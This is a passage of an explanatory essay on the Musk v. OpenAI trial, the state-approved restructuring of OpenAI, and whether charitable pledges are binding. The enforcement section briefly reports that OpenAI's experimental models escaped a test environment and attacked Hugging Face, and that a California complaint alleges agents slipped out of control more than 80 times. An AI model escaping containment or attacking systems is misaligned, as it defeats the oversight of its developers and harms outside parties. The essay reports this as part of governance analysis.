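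Musk's fraud claims lasted almost until the trial. Under California law, making a promise implies an intention to keep it, so making one without that intention can be promissory fraud. Musk said that Altman and Brockman had reassured him in late 2017 and early 2018 that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit while they secretly planned a for-profit. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers decided there was enough evidence of this for a trial. On 10 April, OpenAI still listed both fraud claims among those set for trial. Musk dropped them on 25 April, two days before jury selection, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

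Dropping the fraud claims may have been good tactics. To prove fraud, Musk had to show that he had believed the assurances and acted on them. But he had testified that he already suspected in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and by the time he got most of the assurances he had stopped his quarterly gifts and was paying only rent. He did not have to prove that anyone had lied to show a breach of trust. The disadvantage was that the jury would no longer decide whether the founders had deceived him, the question on which he had his most striking evidence.

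### Brockman's notes

Brockman kept private notes on his computer, and Musk's side called them a diary. In September 2017, during the argument over who would control the proposed company, he wrote that this was their only chance to "get out from Elon". He also asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

Altman and Brockman then told Musk that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit. On 6 November the founders met him again, and Brockman recorded that they had talked about raising money for it. Afterwards he and Sutskever concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected Musk to say, correctly, that they had not been honest with him. He also thought it would be "wrong to steal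 the non-profit from him", and that converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". A few days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

These notes are bad for OpenAI because they plainly show that Brockman knew Musk was wrong about what the founders wanted. But Brockman seems not to have decided what to do yet, since he wrote that it was "not super clear how we get there". The line about a lie can also be read as his reason for not making a promise. He never gave Musk a firm commitment, and OpenAI LP came more than a year later. So the notes are better evidence that the founders hid what they wanted than that they had a settled plan to convert.

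They are also weak evidence of a charitable trust because, like the emails of September 2017, they came after most of Musk's gifts.

### Did the gifts have conditions?

Musk's side told the jury that he had given his $38 million for a specific purpose, to develop open-source AI safely for humanity's benefit and not for anyone's enrichment. OpenAI said the money was general support, and Musk had admitted on the witness stand that nobody set terms for him.

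The judge told the jury that only a gift for a specific purpose creates a trust. According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, her example was a gift to a hospital for research "on a particular disease", rather than to the hospital generally. In January she had used a looser example, a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research". The new example was less helpful to Musk, because a gift for AI research looks more like a gift for medical research in general than one for research on a particular disease. He could still have argued that open-source AI is a particular kind of AI, much as cancer is a particular disease.

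OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had never insisted on a nonprofit, citing his 2017 proposals for a company under his control and for attaching OpenAI to Tesla. The proposals give that argument some support, but a donor can support one conversion and still object to another that he had no part in. The 2017 talks mainly undermine the claim that staying a nonprofit was a fixed condition of every gift from the start.

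The two sides also disagreed about whether the charity had lost anything. OpenAI said its Foundation was now worth $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded charities in the world. Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, replied that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial and mostly made grants instead of doing AI research. He said that a robber who takes $1 million from a bank can't defend himself by pointing to the $100 million he left behind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Molo was right that a large endowment doesn't excuse a breach of trust. But his comparison works only if there was a trust, and the Foundation would not have had most of that money without the investors he objected to.

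### What did Microsoft know?

To win against Microsoft, Musk had to show that the company actually knew of a breach, rather than vaguely suspecting one, and helped with it. His best-known evidence was the March 2018 email in which Microsoft's Kevin Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He also had notes of an October 2020 meeting at which Microsoft executives apparently said "we are effectively owning" OpenAI.

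Scott's email is weaker evidence than it first looks, because he was guessing what the donors would think and did not mention any condition on their gifts. He also wrote it more than a year before Microsoft invested. In the investment agreements of 2019, 2021 and 2023, OpenAI assured Microsoft that the deals would not break its obligations to anyone else. OpenAI did not mention any agreement with Musk in its 2016 application for tax exemption. Nadella testified that Musk had never complained to him about the investments.

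The judge nonetheless thought in January that a jury could infer knowledge from the combined evidence. Microsoft told the jury that it had checked OpenAI carefully and found nothing to suggest it wasn't free to invest. That seems plausible, since there was no signed condition to find.

### How long did Musk have to sue?

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing. For Musk's claims, the clock started when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. Local News Matters gives the limits from the judge's instructions to the jury:

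| Claim | Limit | Date Musk sued | Too late if he knew, or should have known, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Three years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Two years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding the breach (Microsoft) | Three years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

Suppose a charity misused a gift in March 2019, but the donor had no reason to suspect it until September 2021. The deadline for suing would run from September 2021 rather than March 2019. If she sued on 5 August 2024, she would meet a three-year deadline by about a month but miss a two-year deadline by about eleven months.

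Press accounts of the time limits differ. Fortune (2026) mentions only a three-year limit, and MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) gives August 2021 as the cut-off for every claim except the one against Microsoft. The limit for unjust enrichment was almost certainly two years. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had applied that limit in January because the claim depended on treating the parties as if they had an unwritten contract, and California allows two years to sue on one. The discrepancy did not affect the result, because if Musk knew something before August 2021, he also knew it before August 2022, the two-year cut-off.

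### What did Musk know by August 2021?

OpenAI had several dates to choose from, all of them before the earliest cut-off:

| Date | What happened | Time before 5 August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | Musk suspects the other founders of tricking him | Nearly four years |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends him a term sheet for OpenAI LP | Almost three years |
| March 2019 | Altman sends him the draft announcement, and OpenAI publishes the news | Two years and five months |
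| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment | Two years |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that Microsoft has essentially captured OpenAI | Eleven months |

He also knew from the 2017 talks that the other founders were thinking about a for-profit.

Musk told the jury that he realised what was happening in three phases, the last beginning around 2022, according to The Ringer (2026). Finet, in *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*, reports Musk's testimony that he did not object in 2019 because investors' returns were capped, which he thought was compatible with a nonprofit, and that Altman reassured him in 2020. Musk said he concluded that OpenAI had become an ordinary business only when he heard about Microsoft's $10 billion investment, because nobody would invest that much without expecting a large return.

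Musk's answer about 2019 is somewhat persuasive. Altman had told him that investors understood "they should never expect a profit", which made OpenAI LP sound almost like a charity. Altman also seems not to have told him how high the profit cap was or how much the nonprofit had transferred.

Musk's answer about 2020 is much less convincing. When he wrote that Microsoft had captured a charity he had helped to fund, he had reason to find out whether the charity had broken its promises to him. He could afford any lawyer he liked, and his wealth manager had already looked at a term sheet. The jury only had to find that he knew enough that he could have discovered his claim.

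Molo's better argument was that the 2023 deal was a "horse of a different color". The deal gave Microsoft more rights to OpenAI's technology and a larger share of its profits. If it was a separate breach, Musk could hardly have known about it in 2020, and his suit over it was in time. But Musk's main complaint was that OpenAI had become a closed, for-profit business, and OpenAI had taken the most important steps towards that in 2019 and 2020. Although the 2023 deal was much bigger, it continued the same change.

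The defendants' position was also awkward. They had to persuade the jury that Musk should have recognised his claim years earlier, while insisting that he never had a valid one. The two arguments are compatible, because a person can have enough information to bring a bad claim, but the jurors never had to consider whether Musk's claim was valid.

### The verdict and what it left open

The nine jurors' verdict was advisory, so the judge could have rejected it. In April she wrote that she was "highly likely" to accept a finding that Musk had sued too late, according to The Durango Herald. She accepted the jury's unanimous finding, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support" it (Michigan Public, 2026). This is consistent with her January ruling, which decided only that there were issues for a trial to resolve.

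The jury answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form. Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that the jurors ticked "yes" to whether the time limit barred the trust claim, and "yes" again for unjust enrichment. Under the form's instructions, they then skipped the other six questions. Local News Matters reported after the verdict that the claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the trust claim, so the jury never reached the separate November 2021 cut-off.

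The jurors did not decide whether there was a charitable trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether Microsoft had helped. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) wrongly describes the verdict as a finding that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman "did not breach" Musk's charitable trust. The jurors also did not decide two of OpenAI's other defences, laches (an unreasonable delay that harms the other side) and "unclean hands". The "unclean hands" defence was based on Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

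The trial did not cover the nine competition and advertising claims or OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. Musk lost because he sued too late, so no higher court has yet had a reason to consider the judge's ruling that a donor like him has standing to sue.

### What was Musk asking for?

In January 2026 Musk asked that the OpenAI nonprofit pay him personally more than $100 billion. Press reports put the total he sought at between $134 billion and $150 billion. His expert, Paul Wazzan, multiplied the value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk.

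At October 2025 values, the first two steps give about $130 billion. Applying Musk's 29 per cent share of early donations would then have given about $38 billion. To get above $100 billion, Wazzan had to credit Musk with far more than that share, presumably for his ideas, reputation and help with recruiting.

This was a strange remedy for a breach of charitable trust. Musk said that OpenAI had diverted a charity's assets to private people, and he was asking the charity to hand most of its wealth to a private person. On 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial, he changed his mind. He now wanted the money to go to the nonprofit, and he asked the court to:

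- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman as officers;
- order OpenAI to keep its founding commitments, with the court supervising future product releases and fundraising;
- undo the October 2025 restructuring.

OpenAI called this an ambush. It pointed out that Musk had not tried to stop the restructuring before it closed, and that his own nonprofit expert, David Schizer, had testified that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but earlier ones. It also said that under California law only a director, a large enough group of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director. These are good objections, and having a federal judge approve each new version of ChatGPT was never realistic.

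OpenAI's objection to paying the nonprofit is less persuasive. It argued that Musk would then be suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already said he could not do. But if a donor can enforce a charitable trust, the obvious remedy is to return the money to the trust. Otherwise donors could sue only to enrich themselves, and charities have most reason to fear that kind of suit. The judge did not have to choose a remedy because the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late.

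### The appeal

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The verdict supports what OpenAI's leaders had said all along, that he knew about their plans, but it does not show that the plans were lawful.

Fortune reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeal courts rarely overturn findings about what someone knew and when. Musk would probably do better to argue that the judge made a legal mistake, for instance in how she told the jury to treat the 2023 deal. Law360 reported on the day of the verdict that she had yet to issue a written ruling. A party can normally appeal only after a final judgment on the whole case, unless the judge allows an earlier appeal on part of it, so the claims left for the second phase could also delay an appeal. The verdict still stood in late 2026.

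### Can people now loot charities?

The ruling set almost no legal precedent, because other courts do not have to follow a jury's finding about what one donor knew. Musk, however, said it had set a "precedent to loot charities".

The decision also gives little help to anyone who secretly loots a charity, because the time limit for suing does not start until the donor knows or should know about the problem. Hiding the evidence therefore gives the donor more time. Musk lost because OpenAI had announced its for-profit company, Microsoft had announced its investment, and he had complained about the result on social media.

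Musk has a stronger point about gradual change. If a charity becomes commercial in small steps, a donor who sues after the first may be told that nothing serious has happened yet, but waiting for the last may leave it too late to sue. A careful donor can ask for a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses the deadline for suing while the two sides talk. Musk accepted informal reassurances from Altman, and the jury still found that he had sued too late.

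A donor's delay does not prevent the attorney general from suing. Under section 12596 of the California Government Code, the attorney general has ten years to sue over a charity's assets. If that period began when OpenAI moved its staff and technology to the company in 2019, it would end in about 2029, regardless of what Musk knew in 2020.

But nobody can make an attorney general sue. California's attorney general refused to let Musk sue in the state's name, and in October 2025 both California and Delaware approved the restructuring that Musk later asked the court to undo. When a charity changes in public, the greater danger is that its donors wait too long to sue and the attorney general decides not to object.

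## What did the state attorneys general require when OpenAI restructured?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the October 2025 restructuring on condition that the charity kept control of the company. They also required that the company's directors ignore profit when deciding questions of safety, and that a committee of the charity be able to stop a model's release. OpenAI removed its profit caps.

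### Why two states had a say

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's authority comes from a charities statute that also covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI does both.

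An attorney general can demand OpenAI's internal records without suing, whereas Musk had to file a lawsuit before he could see them. California did this in September 2026, when it served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). An attorney general can also negotiate over the whole organisation, rather than just the terms of a single gift as a donor can, and can sue whether or not any donor has complained.

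Attorneys general also have priorities that a donor who gave money to benefit all of humanity may not share. The first commitment in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble emphasises jobs and tax revenue.

### How the plan changed

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed that a new PBC "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors wanted ordinary shares, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. It also said the plan would multiply what donors had given "manyfold".

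Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would leave the PBC too free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). More objections followed in the spring:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2024 | Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, begins her review |
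| 27 December 2024 | OpenAI proposes to end the nonprofit's control |
| 9 April 2025 | Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petition California's attorney general, Rob Bonta |
| 11 April 2025 | Twelve former employees ask to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit |
| Later in April 2025 | Former employees, academics and others publish "Not For Private Gain" |
| 1 May 2025 | Judge Gonzalez Rogers lets some of Musk's claims continue |
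| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control |
| 27–28 October 2025 | California signs its agreement, Delaware announces that it does not object, and the restructuring closes |

In its May announcement, OpenAI (2025) credited "civic leaders" and its talks with the two attorneys general. According to Delaware, OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Neither account mentions donors or former employees. Both are somewhat self-serving, since officials like to take credit and OpenAI did not want to appear to have given in to Musk.

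The April letters cannot have started the states' investigations. Delaware's was already six months old, and Bonta said in October 2025, in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), that his had lasted a year and a half. The letters may still have affected what the two offices asked for. OpenAI did formally answer the April petition, complaining of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), ten days after it had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

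The attorneys general probably mattered most. Both sides of the negotiation say the talks changed the plan, and the two offices could have gone to court to stop it. Civil-society groups come next, because OpenAI itself mentioned civic leaders. Former staff supplied evidence and signatures, but their separate effect is impossible to measure. Among donors, only Musk has an obvious claim to have influenced the outcome. OpenAI reversed itself four days after the judge let part of his case go ahead, and it had a good reason to keep the charity in charge while facing a trial about abandoning it. But little beyond the dates supports that explanation.

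OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 or risk losing a $20 billion investment from SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, according to Sherwood News. The deadline presumably made OpenAI more willing to accept the attorneys general's conditions that autumn.

### Who controls the company now?

The final structure falls between the original one and the December 2024 plan:

| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 |
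|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC | The PBC, whose directors the Foundation appoints |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Everything above the caps | Shares, at a value set by advisers | 26 per cent, plus a right to more shares |
| Safety decisions | Mission ahead of returns | Mission balanced against other interests | Mission only |

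The Foundation's special voting rights come from its Class N shares and last only while it holds them. California's memorandum makes the Foundation's power to appoint directors exclusive, but not its power to remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets, and usually to issue other shares that carry a vote on directors.

The Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares. California gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a move out of the state. Bonta has no veto during that period, so to stop any of these steps he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

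California's notice rule also does not cover a change to the Foundation's own mission, which the directors rewrote in 2020. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include a change of mission.

The attorneys general negotiated over control, safety and money. Neither state's list of commitments includes anything about open source, which Musk said was a condition of his donations, so OpenAI remained free to keep its models secret.

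### Safety decisions and the committee that reviews them

On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.

Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, but tests suggest that criminals could use it to break into hospital computers. An ordinary PBC's directors could weigh the lost sales against the danger. OpenAI's directors may not consider the lost sales, but they could still release the model if they honestly believed that delay would harm humanity more by leaving the market to a less careful rival. The rule restricts only the directors' motives, which are hard to prove.

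The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues", which the memorandum does not define. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by the campaign behind the April 2025 letter, points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

Under the California agreement, the PBC must sign a contract giving the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

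Kolter testified at the 2026 trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers, although he did not say which models the committee delayed or for how long.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The Foundation could probably fix this quickly, because the PBC must give it the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonably needed, the Foundation's board decides.

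### What is the stake worth?

Besides its 26 per cent stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at closing, the Foundation received a warrant, a right to acquire shares at a set price in the future. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, the Foundation gets additional shares, and the number increases with the share price.

The Foundation reported in its tax filing that its equity was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, were worth $26.8 billion. The Foundation had started the year with about $14 million, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the filing.

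By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. That would be roughly 23 per cent of the company's $852 billion valuation in June, which suggests that new share sales had diluted the Foundation's holding. Dilution lowers a shareholder's percentage but not the value of its holding if the new investors pay a fair price. In November OpenAI raised a further $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). A round that size dilutes existing holdings by less than one per cent. Dilution also doesn't affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N shares.

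The stake's original value of $130 billion is about 976 times the $133.2 million that donors gave from 2016 to 2020. OpenAI puts cash gifts at $137 million, and it also received more than $100 million in computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Even with those credits and discounts included, the stake was worth over 500 times what OpenAI received.

By the first ratio, a $1 million gift would correspond to $976 million of the Foundation's stake, but the donor has no claim to any of it because the charity may not pass its assets to private individuals. Someone who invested $1 million in OpenAI LP's first round could have earned up to $100 million under the cap. Donations also produced only part of the gain, since investors later supplied far more capital and employees built the products.

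The Foundation's wealth is mostly in shares, and it has spent little so far. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025. Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion, with no deadline, to health and to making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about half a per cent of its stake. Not For Private Gain contrasts this with the 5 per cent that private foundations must spend. That rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, but the comparison is a fair criticism of a charity whose leaders expect AGI soon.

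### Was 26 per cent a fair price?

California had dealt with a similar question in the 1990s, when some nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. Regulators and consumer groups demanded that Blue Cross account for its charitable assets, and in 1996 the conversion endowed two new health foundations with about $3 billion.

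Such cases led to the principle that a charity should receive the full market value of its business, including its prospects, however little donors put in. Appraisers can estimate this value from expected future profits, the prices of similar companies or buyers' offers. OpenAI's nonprofit was harder to value than an insurer because it held two unusual assets, control of the company and a claim on any profits above the caps.

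The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and ended up with about a quarter. He compared this to a mugger demanding all your money and settling for half.

Whether the nonprofit lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. OpenAI had testified that the caps came to more than $250 billion. If they came to exactly that, and the warrant, later dilution and the timing of payments are ignored, the two arrangements compare like this:

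| Total eventually paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $50 billion | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The break-even point is about $338 billion, or about $676 billion if the caps really added up to $500 billion. The Foundation is better off than under the caps if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse off if it does extremely well, although the warrant would return some of the difference. The caps were meant for the second case, to limit how much investors could make if the company built AGI.

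Altman argued in his May 2025 letter to employees that capped profits made sense when one company might dominate AGI but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is a weak reason for removing the caps, because we would expect more competition to lower profits, and the caps never apply if profits stay low. OpenAI's better argument was that it needed the money and investors wanted ordinary shares.

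Musk's $97.4 billion bid in February 2025 was equal to 62 per cent of OpenAI's latest valuation at the time, far more than the Foundation's 26 per cent stake. But Musk's group would also have gained control, whereas the Foundation kept control when it received its shares. Musk was also a competitor who gained from making the nonprofit's assets look expensive.

OpenAI's board and Delaware each hired independent financial advisers, with Delaware using the investment bank Moelis. California's agreement relies on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. Neither that agreement nor Delaware's announcement includes a valuation, so outsiders cannot check how the advisers valued the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps.

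### Almost the same people on both boards

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. He overstated this, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023. However, the dismissal did not last, which somewhat supports Weissman's point.

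OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance", and the states accepted it with some safeguards. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. Within a year, a second person, in addition to Kolter, had to be serving only on the Foundation's board.

In September 2026 the Foundation filled that place with Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, says that two of the Foundation's eleven directors now have no seat on the PBC's board, and accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. But California's wording was that a "current" Foundation director would serve only on the Foundation's board, which seems to mean that one of the existing directors should have left the PBC's board.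 Delaware required only that two directors have no PBC seat, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that.

A majority of the PBC's directors must also be independent, but the PBC's own board decides which directors qualify. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI made with Cerebras, a chip company, about two months after the California agreement. Altman, Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Disinterested directors can approve such a deal after full disclosure, so these holdings alone don't show that anyone broke the rules. But they illustrate why it matters who decides which directors are independent.

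### Enforcement since the agreements

CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the agreement was full of holes. California can meet senior OpenAI staff every quarter, hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major changes, and take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. But the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and its only parties are OpenAI and the attorney general, so it gives donors and employees no obvious way to enforce it.

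The officials replied that they would keep watching. Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", in a remark that Not For Private Gain quoted in November 2025.

The first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule on safety, partly because in June staff had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The staff's advice looks like poor judgement, but it does not show that directors knew about it or put profit first. OpenAI has not disclosed what the Safety and Security Committee knew before the attack.

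The campaign also had doubts about the Foundation's resources and the independence of the PBC's directors. By September, it had found no sign that OpenAI had amended the PBC's charter or done anything that required 21 days' notice. The PBC had not yet published its first annual mission report, which was due soon.

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without enough supervision. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public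 information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

After the attack, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to strengthen SB 53, California's AI safety law, by adding shutdown controls and independent audits. Those changes would regulate AI developers in general and not alter the Foundation's rights over the PBC.

Bonta sued under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary businesses, so he could have made much the same case against an AI company that had never been a charity. He also sued the Foundation, and any penalty it has to pay would come out of the charitable assets his office is supposed to protect.

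## Are charitable pledges by donors, founders and staff binding?

Most public pledges are not binding. An attorney general can protect money that a charity already holds, but a promise to give later is often only a statement of intent. OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015. About $867 million of that had not arrived by the end of 2020, and OpenAI does not seem to have tried to collect it. Anthropic's seven co-founders made a pledge that was worth $112 billion at the company's IPO price in November 2026, and they are legally free to withdraw it.

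### When does a promise to give become a debt?

Announcing an intention to give is not normally binding. A signed pledge to a named charity may be, but American courts disagree about when to enforce one. Once a donor has transferred money or shares, including to a donor-advised fund (DAF), the gift is complete and the donor usually can't reverse it.

Contract law mostly enforces exchanges. If a donor promises $1 million and asks for nothing back, the charity has given no "consideration", the legal term for what one side gives in return for the other's promise. Judges have found several grounds for enforcing such promises anyway.

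Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College $5,000, payable after her death, for a fund in her name to educate future ministers. She paid $1,000 early and then withdrew the rest. New York's highest court enforced the pledge in *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank* (1927). Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that by accepting the $1,000 the college had implicitly promised to set up the memorial, which made her promise binding. Johnston may never have thought of this as an exchange, and Judge Kellogg dissented because he thought she had offered a gift, not a bargain. His reading seems more natural, but under Cardozo's, any charity that has agreed to name something after a donor has a good argument that the pledge is binding.

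A charity can also argue that it relied on the pledge, for instance by signing a building contract. Section 90(1) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, another of the American Law Institute's summaries, makes a promise binding if the person making it should have expected it to cause someone to act, it did cause that, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. Under Section 90(2), however, a charitable pledge can bind "without proof that the promise induced action".

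In *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell* (1974), Iowa's supreme court adopted that exception while it was still a draft. A telephone company had written to a new college promising $15,000 over three years. The college failed, but the court enforced the promise without asking whether the college had relied on it. In *Pappas v. Bever*, decided the same year about the same college, the donor had signed a form that began "I/we intend to subscribe". The court held that this was only a statement of intention. So even in Iowa, the state whose law most favours charities, a pledge must be worded as a promise to be binding.

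Massachusetts's highest court was stricter in *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989). A dying man had told his rabbi, in front of witnesses, that he would give the synagogue $25,000. The synagogue put the money in its budget and planned to turn a storage room into a library named after him. The court thought this showed only that the synagogue hoped to be paid, and saw no injustice in refusing to enforce an oral promise against his estate. The planned library closely resembles Johnston's memorial fund, but the dying man had not made the library a condition and had paid nothing towards it. Few other courts have followed Iowa's approach, so a careful charity still gets a signature and keeps a record of what it did because of the pledge.

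### Could OpenAI have collected the $1 billion?

In its launch announcement, OpenAI named several funders, including Musk, Altman, Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business, but gave no figure for any of them. It said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

A charity can't create a debt by announcing that other people owe it money. To sue Amazon, for example, OpenAI would have needed a promise from Amazon itself, for an amount that a court could work out. At most, the announcement might have been useful evidence that such promises existed.

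Musk's email offering to cover whatever the others did not provide is much closer to an enforceable promise, because a court could work out a sum from it. The other donors gave about $95 million by the end of 2020. If Musk had guaranteed the rest of the $1 billion, he owed about $905 million, of which he paid $38 million, or 4 per cent.

OpenAI would still have had trouble collecting. Musk wrote to the other founders while they were discussing what to announce, and he set no date for payment. OpenAI could have argued that it relied on his pledge when it hired researchers and publicly presented itself as a billion-dollar project. But it never spent at a rate that assumed the whole billion was coming. A court can limit its award to what fairness requires, so it might have ordered Musk to cover a few months of salaries rather than pay $867 million.

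Arguing that Musk had pledged the money in exchange for something would have been worse for OpenAI. Under Cardozo's reasoning, Johnston owed the college money because the college owed her a memorial. To claim Musk's money on that basis, OpenAI would have had to say what it had promised him in return, and Musk would have said it had promised a nonprofit that published its work. OpenAI later spent two years in court denying that his gifts came with any such terms.

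Charities rarely sue living donors because it deters other donors. By 2019 OpenAI could also raise money from investors, and it would have been odd to pursue Musk for a donation while telling him it had found another way to pay for its research. The pledge may also have helped OpenAI without being paid, by making the project look serious.

### What have Anthropic's founders promised?

Anthropic was never a charity, so its founders' pledge concerns their own shares rather than the company's assets. Dario Amodei set out the pledge in an essay in January 2026. Anthropic repeated it in October 2026 in its S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. It wrote that the seven founders "have each pledged to dedicate 80% of their personal equity" (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). But it also called the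 pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not decided when they will give, how much, or to whom.

No charity could enforce the Anthropic founders' pledge, even in Iowa. The founders have named no recipient, and Anthropic's wording is weaker than "I/we intend to subscribe", which the court in *Pappas* held was not binding.

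The promise may also have become slightly narrower. In June, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) described it as 80 per cent of the founders' "wealth", whereas the pledge in the S-1 covers only their personal equity in Anthropic. The difference is probably small today, because most of their wealth must be in Anthropic shares. It could matter later if a founder sells shares and invests the proceeds in something else that does well.

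The value of the pledge has changed a lot within a year. When investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the pledge was estimated at $37.8 billion. If that was 80 per cent of the founders' holdings, they held $47.25 billion, or 12.4 per cent of the company. By the time of the S-1, the founders held about 1.69 billion shares. Anthropic said in June that 846.8 million shares were 5 per cent of the company, so the founders then had about 10 per cent. A similar calculation gives about 9.4 per cent after the public offering.

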